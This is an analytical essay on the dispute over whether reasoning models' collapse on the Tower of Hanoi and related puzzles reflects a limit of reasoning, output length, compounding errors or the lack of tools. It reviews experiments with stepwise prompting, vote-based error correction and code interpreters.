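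A model that can write the program for fifteen disks can almost certainly write the one for eight, so the failures on the eight-disk puzzle probably did not come from lacking a method. Apple's pseudocode experiment supports the same conclusion. The two sides disagree less about what the models could do on the Tower of Hanoi than about which part of it counts as reasoning.

### The joke and the objections that survive it

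Lawsen explained the comment in a blog post, *When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral*. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he said that it was a joke filled with errors and that seeing it spread so widely was "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, quotes the part of the post where Lawsen realizes the joke has misfired. Lawsen had meant the paper as "obvious satire", but a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about the same quality.

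Some readers still took it seriously months later. Hongsup Shin (2025) discussed it as a rebuttal by Anthropic researchers in a November write-up for the Austin ML Journal Club. Shin added a correction six days later, after a colleague at the company explained what it was.

Marcus cites the admission as a reason to dismiss the rebuttal, which he calls an "error-ridden joke". He is right that it contains errors, and the token formula is not the only one. Chan, who had recommended the rebuttal to readers, later added a note calling it "quite sloppy". The rebuttal states without a source that River Crossing is NP-hard and Blocks World is in PSPACE, labels for problems that become very hard to solve as they grow. Chan thinks the Blocks World label is wrong, because a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and doubts that the River Crossing label applies to the version with actors and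 agents.

But the proof that six pairs can't cross in a boat for three is sound even if Lawsen was joking, and Kellogg counts the impossible puzzle among the comment's legitimate points. The Lua result depends on trusting the person who reports it, so it would be weak evidence on its own. However, Chan and Goedecke both say that such models can write a program for the puzzle, and the Apple team doesn't dispute it.

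Another objection is that the models may have been unwilling, rather than unable, to write out the full solution. Shin calls this a legitimate concern but notes that it doesn't fully explain why models failed even when the prompt included pseudocode for the algorithm. Chan and Goedecke reply that the models already knew the Hanoi algorithm. Adding it to the prompt also didn't shorten the list of moves, so a model that gives up because of the length would give up at the same puzzle size either way. The pseudocode result therefore can't show whether the models were unable to execute the algorithm or stopped trying.

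### What a failure of execution would show

Chan's main argument doesn't depend on any fault in the experiments. He says that even if language models could never carry out thousands of steps by hand without an error, it wouldn't follow that they can't reason, because reasoning isn't something a system either has or lacks. People catch balls without solving differential equations, and most mathematicians rely on intuition instead of writing formal proofs. A learner may start by memorizing examples, then pick up shallow rules of thumb, and later find rules that apply more widely. Any system with limited computing power has to rely on such rules, so Chan thinks the useful question is how well they carry over to the problems people care about.

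Chan would therefore count other evidence alongside the move list. The models could write the algorithm in Python, explain how to solve the puzzle, and give shorter solutions that fit within their limits, which suggests to him that they understood it. He doubts that he could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and says he would write a script instead.

The example of catching a ball supports only part of this. A person can catch a ball without being able to state the theory, while a model that writes the Hanoi program but fails at the list has the opposite problem. Both cases show that it is possible to have one ability without the other, but not that stating a method is the better sign of reasoning. For a job that consists of following a long procedure exactly, stating the method would be the less useful ability.

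Chan is more convincing about the scope of the Apple team's conclusion. As he says, claiming that models can't execute hundreds of steps is very different from claiming that they can't reason in general. He thinks a claim of a fundamental limit should rest on strong empirical trends or a theoretical result that applies in practice, not on a few toy puzzles. It should also explain why the limit matters for the things models do well, such as writing software, and why further research won't remove it. Apple's experiments don't meet that standard, although the team could still be right about the models it tested.

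Chan also questions judging the language model alone, since products such as ChatGPT already give it a code interpreter, which runs the programs it writes. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) argue similarly in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*. They accept that the collapse occurred and praise the study's rigour, but call the result an "agentic gap" and argue that features of the experiment undermine the conclusion about an intrinsic limit. Testing a model with an interpreter makes sense for someone who wants the puzzle solved, but it doesn't answer the Apple team's question about the model alone.

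## Does the collapse remain when the answer is split into short pieces?

A tester can ask for a few moves at a time, which shortens each answer without handing the work to a computer program. If models failed at eight disks only because the list was long, they should succeed when no single answer is long. Models given the puzzle in pieces have still had trouble at eight disks, and in one design at four, but a system built on a small model has made more than a million correct moves in a row. Whether splitting helps depends on how length causes the failure and on what happens after a model makes a mistake.

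### What compounding errors predict

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, regardless of earlier moves, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of writing M moves without error is then p^M. In the Tower of Hanoi, each added disk roughly doubles M, so even a very reliable model starts to fail quite suddenly as disks are added.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect list at p = 0.99 | At p = 0.999 | At p = 0.9999 |
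|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* turns the formula around. The length H at which the success rate falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 moves without an error. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 moves, and at 99.99 per cent, 6,931. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows about ten times as many moves, which is enough for about three more disks. The paper concludes that small gains on short tests, which look like slowing progress, can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

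Under these assumptions, splitting the list does not change the probability of success. Ten pieces of 100 moves all succeed with probability (p^100)^10 = p^1000, the same as one list of 1,000 moves. A model that still fails when it answers in pieces may therefore be failing because of the puzzle's length. Splitting does remove the constraint of a token budget, any tendency to avoid long answers, and interference from text the model has already written.

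Interference could have a large effect. With q = 2, the noise formula in *A model of errors in transformers* implies that a model that writes 100 moves correctly 80 per cent of the time would almost never fail on 10. Ten fresh starts of 10 moves each would then almost always succeed, although extrapolating the formula this far is speculative. The paper reports that a constant, independent error rate fits its data poorly. The data cover about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including arithmetic, list reversal and the Tower of Hanoi.

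If the error rate is constant, the first mistake comes at move k with probability p^(k − 1)(1 − p), which doesn't depend on the number of disks. Among lists that fail, the average first mistake should come later on a taller tower, because a longer list leaves room for late mistakes. At p = 0.999, it would be around move 426 with ten disks and move 931 with twelve.

Apple's team reported the opposite tendency, with some runs failing before move 50 at twelve disks and some getting past move 100 at ten. But individual runs are weak evidence of a trend. A model that errs once in 100 moves on average will fail before move 50 in 39 per cent of runs and get past move 100 in 37 per cent, whatever the size of the tower. Even an average over 25 runs would typically vary by about 20 moves by chance. A gap of 50 moves between two such averages would be suggestive, but a firm conclusion would need more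 runs.

### Stepwise prompts and a dialogue between two models

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* tested splitting the answer with Gemini 2.5 Pro on towers of three to ten disks, with ten trials at each size. It used Apple's prompts with small changes. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves, and the next prompt started from the position the model had reached.

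The model still began to have trouble at about eight disks. The team concludes that output limits can't fully explain the collapse, and that a cognitive limit explains the rest. The result supports the claim about output limits better than the claim about cognition. To finish the eight-disk puzzle half the time, a model must get 99.7 per cent of its moves right. The stepwise design did not correct mistakes, so about three errors per thousand moves would be enough to cause the trouble at eight disks, even in a model that had learned the method perfectly.

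The comparison with one long answer is also indirect. The team compared its Gemini results with curves for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, so the model changed along with the format. It estimated those curves by eye from Apple's plots. With only ten trials, five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent.

Splitting the answer can also make the next move harder to find. A model that starts from the beginning can follow a rule, such as moving the smallest disk on every odd-numbered move. If it receives a position from the middle of the solution, without the previous move or the move number, it has to work out where that position falls in the solution.

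The team's other design made performance worse. Two copies of the model shared a memory and took turns proposing moves, and each had to infer the current position from the other's latest moves. They began to struggle at four disks, which can be solved in 15 moves. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth indefinitely without reaching the goal. A 15-move answer is too short for length to explain the failure. The dialogue shortened each answer but required the models to reconstruct the position and to coordinate, and either requirement could have caused the loops.

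### Long river crossings that succeed and short ones that fail

The same team reran River Crossing using only puzzles that have a solution. It varied the boat's capacity from two to four people and the number of pairs from 2 to 100, again with ten trials each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which needs nearly 200 crossings. It used the most tokens and succeeded least often with four and five pairs and a boat for three, although both of those puzzles can be solved in 11 crossings or fewer.

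On this puzzle, the versions with long answers were the easy ones. With a boat for four, the solver can repeat one simple cycle until everyone is across, but with a boat for three no such cycle exists and most choices lead to a dead end. A model can evidently write a long list when the steps repeat, and its failures with the smaller boat suggest that it struggles to search for a solution.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* attributes Apple's poor River Crossing results to unsolvable puzzles, but this can't explain the collapse at three pairs, where the puzzles are solvable. The puzzles Gemini did poorly on were also solvable.

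### An environment that keeps track of the disks

Models may fail because they lose track of where the disks are, which software can track for them. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* had models move one disk at a time by calling a tool. The environment blocked illegal moves and returned the new position, and each prompt included the full history of moves. Accuracy collapsed at a smaller puzzle size than when the same models wrote the whole solution at once.

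The models mostly failed by looping back to positions they had already visited. With eight disks, they repeated an earlier continuation on about 40 per cent of these returns. The paper also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a player who picks legal moves at random. As the number of disks increased, the models' choices moved further from both, which suggests that they were following fixed but wrong habits.

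Compounding errors explain this result less well than they explain the stepwise result. Every move in the Tower of Hanoi can be undone, so a legal but unhelpful move lengthens the game without ending it, and a model that kept working toward the goal would recover. The one-pass format may also have overstated the models' ability, since they could recite a solution from their training data. The paper gives this as a reason for using the environment.

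The evidence is limited, though. The paper reports single runs on towers of up to eight disks. For the environment tests, it lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, but not the reasoning versions used in the one-pass tests. Each prompt also contained every earlier move, so mistakes accumulated in the models' input.

### How a model's own mistakes affect its next step

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* shows why such a record could do harm. The prompt in its execution test contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the tester names one or more words, and the model looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

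All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But without written working, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was getting the total right less than half the time within 15 turns. The error rate on individual turns also rose.

To find out why, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones. When the history contained no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the team inserted, the more often the models got turn 100 wrong, and larger models were no less susceptible. The paper calls this self-conditioning, and suggests that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation will follow a text full of errors with more errors. Removing the old turns from the prompt reduced the effect.

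Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models kept about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Models that read their full history but don't reason at length are the most likely to repeat their mistakes, so the loops in the Tower of Hanoi environment test may be weak evidence of how a reasoning model would play.

The paper also measured how many additions a model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written working, even very large models could not manage more than six. With it, the differences between reasoning models were large:

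| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, Gemini's 120 steps would correspond to 99.8 per cent accuracy per step. At that rate it would complete the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi 62 per cent of the time, nine disks 39 per cent and ten disks 15 per cent. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it puts the decline close to where Gemini's stepwise runs ran into difficulty, without assuming any failure to understand the puzzle. A model can add numbers in any order or in groups, whereas each Hanoi move depends on the position before it, so the figures may overstate how long these models can follow a strictly sequential procedure.

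### A million moves without an error

If small errors compound, they need to be caught early. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with a system called MAKER, which solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in 1,048,575 moves without an error. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not write out long reasoning.

For each move, MAKER goes through the same cycle:

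1. A program sends the model the solution strategy, the current position and the previous move, and nothing else.
2. The model replies with one move and the position that results.
3. The program discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The program repeats the request until one answer has three more votes than any other. It adopts that answer and passes the new position to the next call.

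The vote doesn't use an answer key. It works because the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case, then the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and a required lead of k = 3, voting selects a wrong move about once in a million moves. This would give a 34 per cent chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle, but requiring a lead of four raises it to 99 per cent. With p = 0.999, a lead of three is enough for 99.9 per cent. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves.

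Discarding long or badly formatted replies mattered more than its small effect on average accuracy suggests. Roughly 0.1% of replies up to about 700 tokens long were wrong, compared with about 10% of longer ones. A lenient parser that repaired badly formatted replies increased the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. In this task, formatting errors often accompanied faulty reasoning, so a strict scorer was partly detecting reasoning errors.

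Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rate on single moves and found that it hardly changed as the number of disks increased. OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the models that collapsed in Apple's test, had the lowest error rate of the proprietary models they compared. A move in a tall tower is therefore hardly any harder than one in a short tower when the model is given the strategy and the current position. Something about producing the whole solution must make models less reliable from the start, as Apple's team observed.

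In MAKER, the prompt contained the method, and a program carried the position from one call to the next and counted the votes, so the result does not show that GPT-4.1-mini can solve the puzzle by itself. The team chose this design to measure execution separately from what it calls insight. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls such surrounding software the "harness". It lists as an open problem how much of the ability to complete long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness.

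### Steps on which voting fails

Voting lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. If a model gets a particular move right 40 per cent of the time and its wrong replies are all the same, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes gives the right move 23 per cent of the time. Requiring a larger lead lowers that figure further.

*LEAD* found moves of this kind in Checker Jumping. It gave the same model the strategy and compared three ways of producing the answer: one long response, repeated restarts with the length of each response left to the model, and a separate call for every move. One call per move generally worked best on both puzzles. This is better evidence that splitting helps than the comparison between Gemini and Apple's models, because the model and the strategy stayed the same.

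On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini was at most 8 per cent on every move, so voting could correct the errors. In Checker Jumping, o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but it got a few moves wrong more than half the time once there were 12 checkers of each colour.

The answer format was partly to blame for the failure. The model usually chose the right move but then miscopied the board, dropping one R from a long row of Rs. GPT-5.2 instead added an extra B. Hanoi disks are numbered, so the model never has to copy a long row of identical symbols. The paper suggests numbering the checkers or the squares but leaves testing this to future work. If numbering removed the errors, it would show that the notation caused what looks like a limit on reasoning.

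More context can also help a model get a hard move right. When GPT-5.2 started from the position just before one move in the 15-checker puzzle, it got that move right only half the time. When it started two or three moves earlier and wrote several moves in sequence, it got the same move right every time. The LEAD method uses this effect when single-move replies disagree. It prompts the model for eight-move runs from the current and previous positions, then takes a vote among those runs on the disputed move.

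| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |

These are success rates for o4-mini. The improvement required many more tokens. With 12 checkers of each colour, LEAD used about 5.6 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.3 million for voting and 0.4 million for single calls.

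Taken together, the designs differ in more than the length of each answer:

| Design | What the model receives | What happens to a wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise prompts | Current position | It stays, and the trial fails |
| Two-model dialogue | Shared memory and the other model's latest moves | It stays, and the models can loop |
| Environment | Current position and full history | The software blocks it if illegal; otherwise it stays |
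| MAKER | Strategy, current position and previous move | Other replies can outvote it |
| LEAD | Strategy and current position | Votes and longer runs can correct it |

Splitting the answer worked best when the prompt supplied the strategy and a short, accurate description of the position, and when the system could correct mistakes. It helped little or not at all when the model had to plan from an unfamiliar position or read its own uncorrected mistakes. Length may therefore still have mattered despite the failures, though MAKER's success doesn't show that it was the only problem.

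### Newer models and long move lists

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single long answer but makes sure it fits. It allows about 12 tokens per Hanoi move and leaves out towers whose solutions would come too close to a model's output limit. For a limit of 32,000 tokens, it stops at eight disks. This prevents unfair tests at large sizes, but the output limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where Apple's models had plenty of room.

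*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) used nine kinds of puzzle to test six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models had to give complete solutions in a fixed format. All six solved the first two difficulty levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth.

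The paper marks an answer "Collapse" if it is incomplete or the scorer can't read it, and "Fail" if it is readable but breaks the rules. If the Hanoi results follow this scheme, the other four models did not produce a usable list of moves. They could just as easily have stopped early or had a formatting problem as been unable to find the moves.

An abrupt collapse as puzzles grow is weak evidence that a model lacks a sound method. Utsho and colleagues argue that it suggests pattern matching, because a model with a genuine method should decline gradually. But they also approximate the chance of success as p raised to the number of moves, where p is the chance of getting each move right. For the Tower of Hanoi, that formula gives an abrupt fall even when p is constant.

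Several of the 2025 failures no longer hold for every model:

- **River Crossing.** Apple's models failed with three pairs. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable where the other models tested by Utsho and colleagues often collapsed.
- **Checker Jumping.** Apple's models failed with four checkers of each colour. With the strategy and the *LEAD* method, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 of each colour, or 323 moves, 80 per cent of the time, even at a low reasoning effort. Models working alone still do much worse. In the test by Utsho and colleagues, several collapsed at the second level and all of them by the fifth or sixth.
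- **Following a supplied plan.** GPT-5 carried out more than 2,000 additions in one turn, so a few hundred steps is not a general ceiling for language models.

Later models outperform even the newest of these, so the results are a lower limit on what models could do at the end of 2026. They are evidence against a fixed barrier at the sizes Apple reported. The newer models tested may still make errors on long lists, since a lower error rate would also move the collapse to a larger size.

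### An experiment that would separate the causes

A decisive test would use one model and one tower, and change only how the tester divides the solution. The eight-disk puzzle is convenient because its 255 moves divide evenly into pieces of 1, 15 or 51 moves. The tester would start every piece from the correct position, so that a mistake in one couldn't affect the next. The tester would also record both the error rate per move and the number of completed puzzles.

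| Cause of the failure | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Independent slips | The same error rate per move at every piece length |
| Interference from earlier text | More errors in longer pieces, especially towards the end |
| Reluctance to write a long list | Careful short pieces; long ones abandoned or filled in without working |
| No reliable method | Errors even in one-move pieces, until the prompt supplies the strategy |

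The tester would run each version with and without the strategy in the prompt. The tester would also compare how the model performs from the same position when given no history, a correct history, or a history with mistakes. Twenty runs of the puzzle would yield about 5,100 moves per version, enough to distinguish an error rate of one in a thousand (about 5 mistakes) from four in a thousand (about 20).

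*LEAD* comes closest to this design, but it always gave the model the strategy and restarted it from positions the model itself had reached. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* manipulated the history, but its task involved only adding numbers. Combining the two approaches on the Tower of Hanoi would require only existing techniques, several thousand short calls to a model, and someone to read the long answers that stop early.

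## Does writing a program show the same ability as carrying out the steps?

When a prompt asks for a program that generates the moves instead of a list of moves, the answer is much shorter, an interpreter (the software that runs code) carries out the steps, and the model may be able to recall a published algorithm instead of working one out. Any of these differences could explain why a model does better with code.

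Writing a program and carrying out its steps are separate abilities. In one set of tests, four models wrote a correct Tower of Hanoi program every time but could not list the moves for nine disks. On another puzzle, two of the same models usually made the right moves but rarely wrote a working program.

### Three ways to use code

Papers about models with "tools" describe at least three arrangements, which ask different things of the model:

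- **No interpreter.** The model writes a program and then has to work out the result itself, in text.
- **A single run.** An interpreter runs the program once, and the output counts as the answer. The model never sees the output, so it can't fix a bug.
- **Repeated use.** The model reads the output or error message from each run and can then correct the program or change its method.

Lawsen's Lua test is closest to a single run, because the prompt asked for one finished function.

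### Word problems with and without an interpreter

In two papers from November 2022, the model wrote a program, and a single run of that program did the arithmetic. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each. The model writes lines such as `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost`, and Python does the sums.

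The test questions came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from a harder version that replaces one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits.

| How Codex answered | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Program, run by Python | 72.0% | 61.2% |
| Program, result worked out by Codex | 23.2% | not reported |

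With larger numbers in the questions, accuracy fell by 42.5 points when the model used chain of thought but by only 10.8 points when it wrote programs. Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of written solutions to the easy and hard versions of the same question, and in 16 pairs the reasoning was nearly identical. The model usually set up the right calculation but made mistakes carrying it out.

The last row of the table shows that the interpreter caused the improvement. Without it, the model did far worse answering in code than in ordinary language. This is probably because the programs name each quantity without stating its value, so the model had to do all the arithmetic at once at the end, whereas a chain of thought records each intermediate result.

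Writing the program still required the model to understand the question. When the example programs used random letters instead of meaningful variable names, accuracy fell from 71.8 to 59.0 per cent. Variable names don't affect how Python runs a program, so the loss must come from how the model wrote the programs. Coding skill matters too. An early model that was weak at code, text-davinci-001, did better with a chain of thought than with programs.

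*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested Codex on five sets of mathematics problems and three sets of company finance questions. Writing programs instead of text answers raised its average accuracy from 56.7 to 68.9 per cent. The gain was largest on one of the financial sets, where the numbers often run into the millions. Accuracy on that set rose from 40.4 to 64.5 per cent, even though the scoring allowed small rounding errors in the text answers. With GPT-4, programs added about 5 percentage points on GSM8K and 16 on the same financial set.

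Chen and colleagues argue for separating computation from reasoning because language models make arithmetic errors, can't solve some kinds of equation, and are very inefficient at expressing repetition. Three years later, critics raised much the same objection to Apple's use of move lists.

Each program in these two papers solves a single word problem, so the model has to build it from the question and can't just reproduce a well-known algorithm, as it could for the Tower of Hanoi. A correct program for a new word problem is therefore better evidence of reasoning than a correct Tower of Hanoi program.

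### The Apple puzzles with tools

In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) gave the four Apple puzzles to DeepSeek-V3, its reasoning version DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen 3 with its thinking mode off and on. Each model had five attempts at each of six puzzle sizes. The table shows how many attempts succeeded.

| Puzzle | Form of the answer | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3 Thinking |
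|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 7 disks | Move list | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Code the model executes itself | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| | Program run by Python | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hanoi, 9 disks | Move list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Code the model executes itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Program run by Python | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Checker Jumping, 3 of each colour | Move list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Program run by Python | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
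| River Crossing, 3 pairs | Move list | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Program run by Python | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks World, 3 blocks | Move list | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | Program run by Python | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Blocks World, 13 blocks | Move list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Program run by Python | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

On Tower of Hanoi, every model succeeded at every size up to 13 disks when it had an interpreter. When the models had to execute their own code without one, none succeeded at nine disks or more. The prompts for the two conditions were not identical, but the results agree with Apple's pseudocode experiment, in which giving models the algorithm did not help.

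Song and colleagues suggest that output limits may explain the failures Apple found, but their own results at nine disks don't support this. The nine-disk solution has 511 moves and takes about 5,100 tokens, less than even DeepSeek-V3's limit of 8,000. A scratchpad that let a model spread its answer over up to five responses and carry notes between them didn't help at nine disks either.

In Blocks World, both reasoning models wrote programs that worked at every size. The other two models wrote such programs only once or twice in five attempts, and scored the same at 3 blocks as at 13. This is what we would expect if success depended on whether the program contained a general method. The number of steps no longer matters because the model doesn't carry them out.

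Writing a general program can be harder than solving one small case. With three blocks, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3 without thinking solved the puzzle directly in nine of ten attempts, but only three of their ten programs worked. The samples are small, but a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

On River Crossing, only DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with a program, in four of five attempts at every size. These numbers can't all be right, because the paper states that it used Apple's original boat sizes but counts successes with 7 to 13 pairs, and a boat for three can't take more than five pairs across. Either the boat was larger or the checker accepted illegal crossings, so the successes at smaller sizes are uncertain too.

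No model solved the Checker Jumping puzzle in any condition, even with three checkers of each colour. Song and colleagues conclude that models still can't solve some hard reasoning tasks even with tools. But the board has only 140 possible arrangements at that size, and a standard search program would find the 15-move solution almost instantly. The failures could also come from programs that printed the moves in a notation the scorer couldn't read. The paper doesn't break down the failures, so it is hard to tell whether this happened.

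The paper's main claim is that reasoning models with tools consistently outperform models that don't reason at length. The Blocks World results support this. On the Tower of Hanoi, however, all four models get full marks once Python runs the code, and on Checker Jumping all four score zero.

### What repeated use adds

A model that sees its program's output can detect that its method is wrong. Khan and colleagues, who attribute Apple's results to the lack of tools, report, for example, that OpenAI's o4-mini without tools failed on River Crossing puzzles such as five pairs with a boat for three. In some cases it answered that a solvable puzzle was impossible. With a Python interpreter, both o4-mini and the non-reasoning model GPT-4o solved the five-pair puzzle, typically with a program that tried every possible sequence of crossings.

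With 20 pairs and a boat for four, trying every possibility takes too long. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a plausible but wrong plan, ran it, and presented an invalid solution. The first plan from o4-mini was also wrong, but the model simulated it, found that it failed, and switched to a method that worked. A test with a single run would have failed both models, even though o4-mini could correct its mistake.

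The evidence from Khan and colleagues is a handful of chat logs. The 20-pair puzzle supports their case poorly because Gemini 2.5 Pro has solved the 100-pair version in text alone. The five-pair puzzle is better evidence that the interpreter helped, but it did so by doing the search, which is part of what Apple wanted to test.

### Solutions that fit a token budget only as code

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give a more general argument. They call a strategy feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model can produce at least one response that uses it within B tokens. A loop in a program takes the same few tokens however many times it runs, but a text that describes every round grows with the number of rounds. So for any budget, there is a problem size at which a step-by-step strategy fits as code but not as text. A model with an interpreter can also ignore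 it and answer in text, so in principle having the interpreter doesn't reduce what the model can do.

The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi is an extreme case, with a move list of about 10 million tokens and a program of about a hundred. But Lin and Xu also count the interpreter's output toward the budget, so a program that prints all its moves back into the model's context uses as many tokens as the list. Their argument applies to this puzzle only if the moves go straight to the scorer. It works better for problems with a short result, such as a single number.

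The argument also applies to particular strategies rather than to the problems themselves. Adding the whole numbers from one to ten million one at a time in text would exceed any ordinary token limit, but a model that knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can get the same answer in a line.

Lin and Xu also prove that an interpreter makes some responses likely that a text-only model would almost never produce. Their proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a fixed but random string of m bits for each input. A model without access to the box cannot work out the string by reasoning and has only a 2^−m chance of guessing it. The proof is correct, but it tells us little about whether text-only models reason badly, because it relies on a difference in access to information.

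A test of the theory used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 512 hard competition problems. One version of the model had a code interpreter and the other worked only in text. Each had 256 attempts per problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct. The version with the interpreter solved 15.4 per cent of the problems that the text-only version never solved, and failed to solve 1.8 per cent of those that the text-only version did solve.

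That is a gain of about 79 of the 512 problems and a loss of 9. The gain was about 9 points even on the problems that depended least on computation. In some of these problems, the model used code to test a guess before proving it. The paper describes the tool-using version as trained by reinforcement learning and the text-only version only as Qwen3-8B, so part of the gain may come from the extra training.

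Offering a model a tool can lower its score. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-Thinking on hard competition mathematics fell from 66 to 58 per cent when they enabled a Python tool. Because the model made almost no calls to the tool, the interpreter could hardly have caused the loss, and the change in the prompt format probably did.

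An interpreter will also run a program that is based on wrong assumptions. In one of the paper's examples, the model worked through a counting problem in text and got 75.625, which is impossible because a count must be a whole number. It then made a single call to Python using the same wrong assumptions, and the program rounded the result down to 75. The correct answer was 88. A model trained to compute throughout its working, instead of once at the end, got it right.

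*From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that access to an interpreter raised models' final accuracy by up to 19.3 points, but their written reasoning became shallower, and it became less coherent as they called the interpreter more often. Scoring only the final answers would miss this decline in reasoning.

### Is the model recalling a known program?

Shojaee and colleagues reject code as evidence because a model may have memorized the solution. A tester can check for this by changing the rules. Suppose disks may move only between neighbouring pegs, so that none can go straight from peg 0 to peg 2. The smaller disks then have to cross three times and the largest disk has to move twice, which gives

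L(n) = 3L(n − 1) + 2 = 3^n − 1

or 26 moves for three disks instead of seven. The standard program moves the largest disk directly between the outer pegs, so a model that merely recites it will fail. This variant also appears in textbooks, and a rule that the tester has invented would be a stronger check.

Even on an unfamiliar puzzle, a model can recall a general search method. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested twelve models on puzzles in which the solver rearranges a sequence of items using a fixed set of operations. The models solved 76 to 94 per cent of the puzzles with tools and 17 to 42 per cent in text. A breadth-first search, which tries all one-step solutions, then all two-step solutions and so on, solves these puzzles in under a tenth of a second. A model can use this known algorithm instead of inventing one, but it still has to recognize that the method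 applies and code the puzzle's rules correctly.

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) tests the recall objection more strictly because each task has its own rule. The solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid, getting every cell right. A model can answer with a program that performs the change, which researchers call induction, or write the resulting grid directly, which they call transduction.

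Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained models of the same design on the same problems, either to write a program or to give the answer directly. The two kinds of model solved different tasks. Programs worked better for precise calculation and for combining several ideas, while direct answers worked better for looser visual patterns. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the best system of each kind scored about 40 per cent that year, and all the top entries combined the two approaches.

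One explanation, from *Exactness at Inference* (2026), is that a program does exactly what its code specifies, so its parts can be combined without adding error, whereas errors build up when one approximation feeds into another. But a program does badly if the language model can't describe the pattern precisely enough to code it. *Tycho* (2026), a system for the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, therefore lets the language model write a program that models the puzzle but doesn't require it to.

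Later results still favour programs, but not only because of the form of the answer. In the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), systems that only write programs reach 79 per cent on the first version of ARC, systems that only answer directly reach about 40 per cent, and systems that combine the two reach 80 to 94 per cent. These systems use different models and very different amounts of computing, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of the answer representation.

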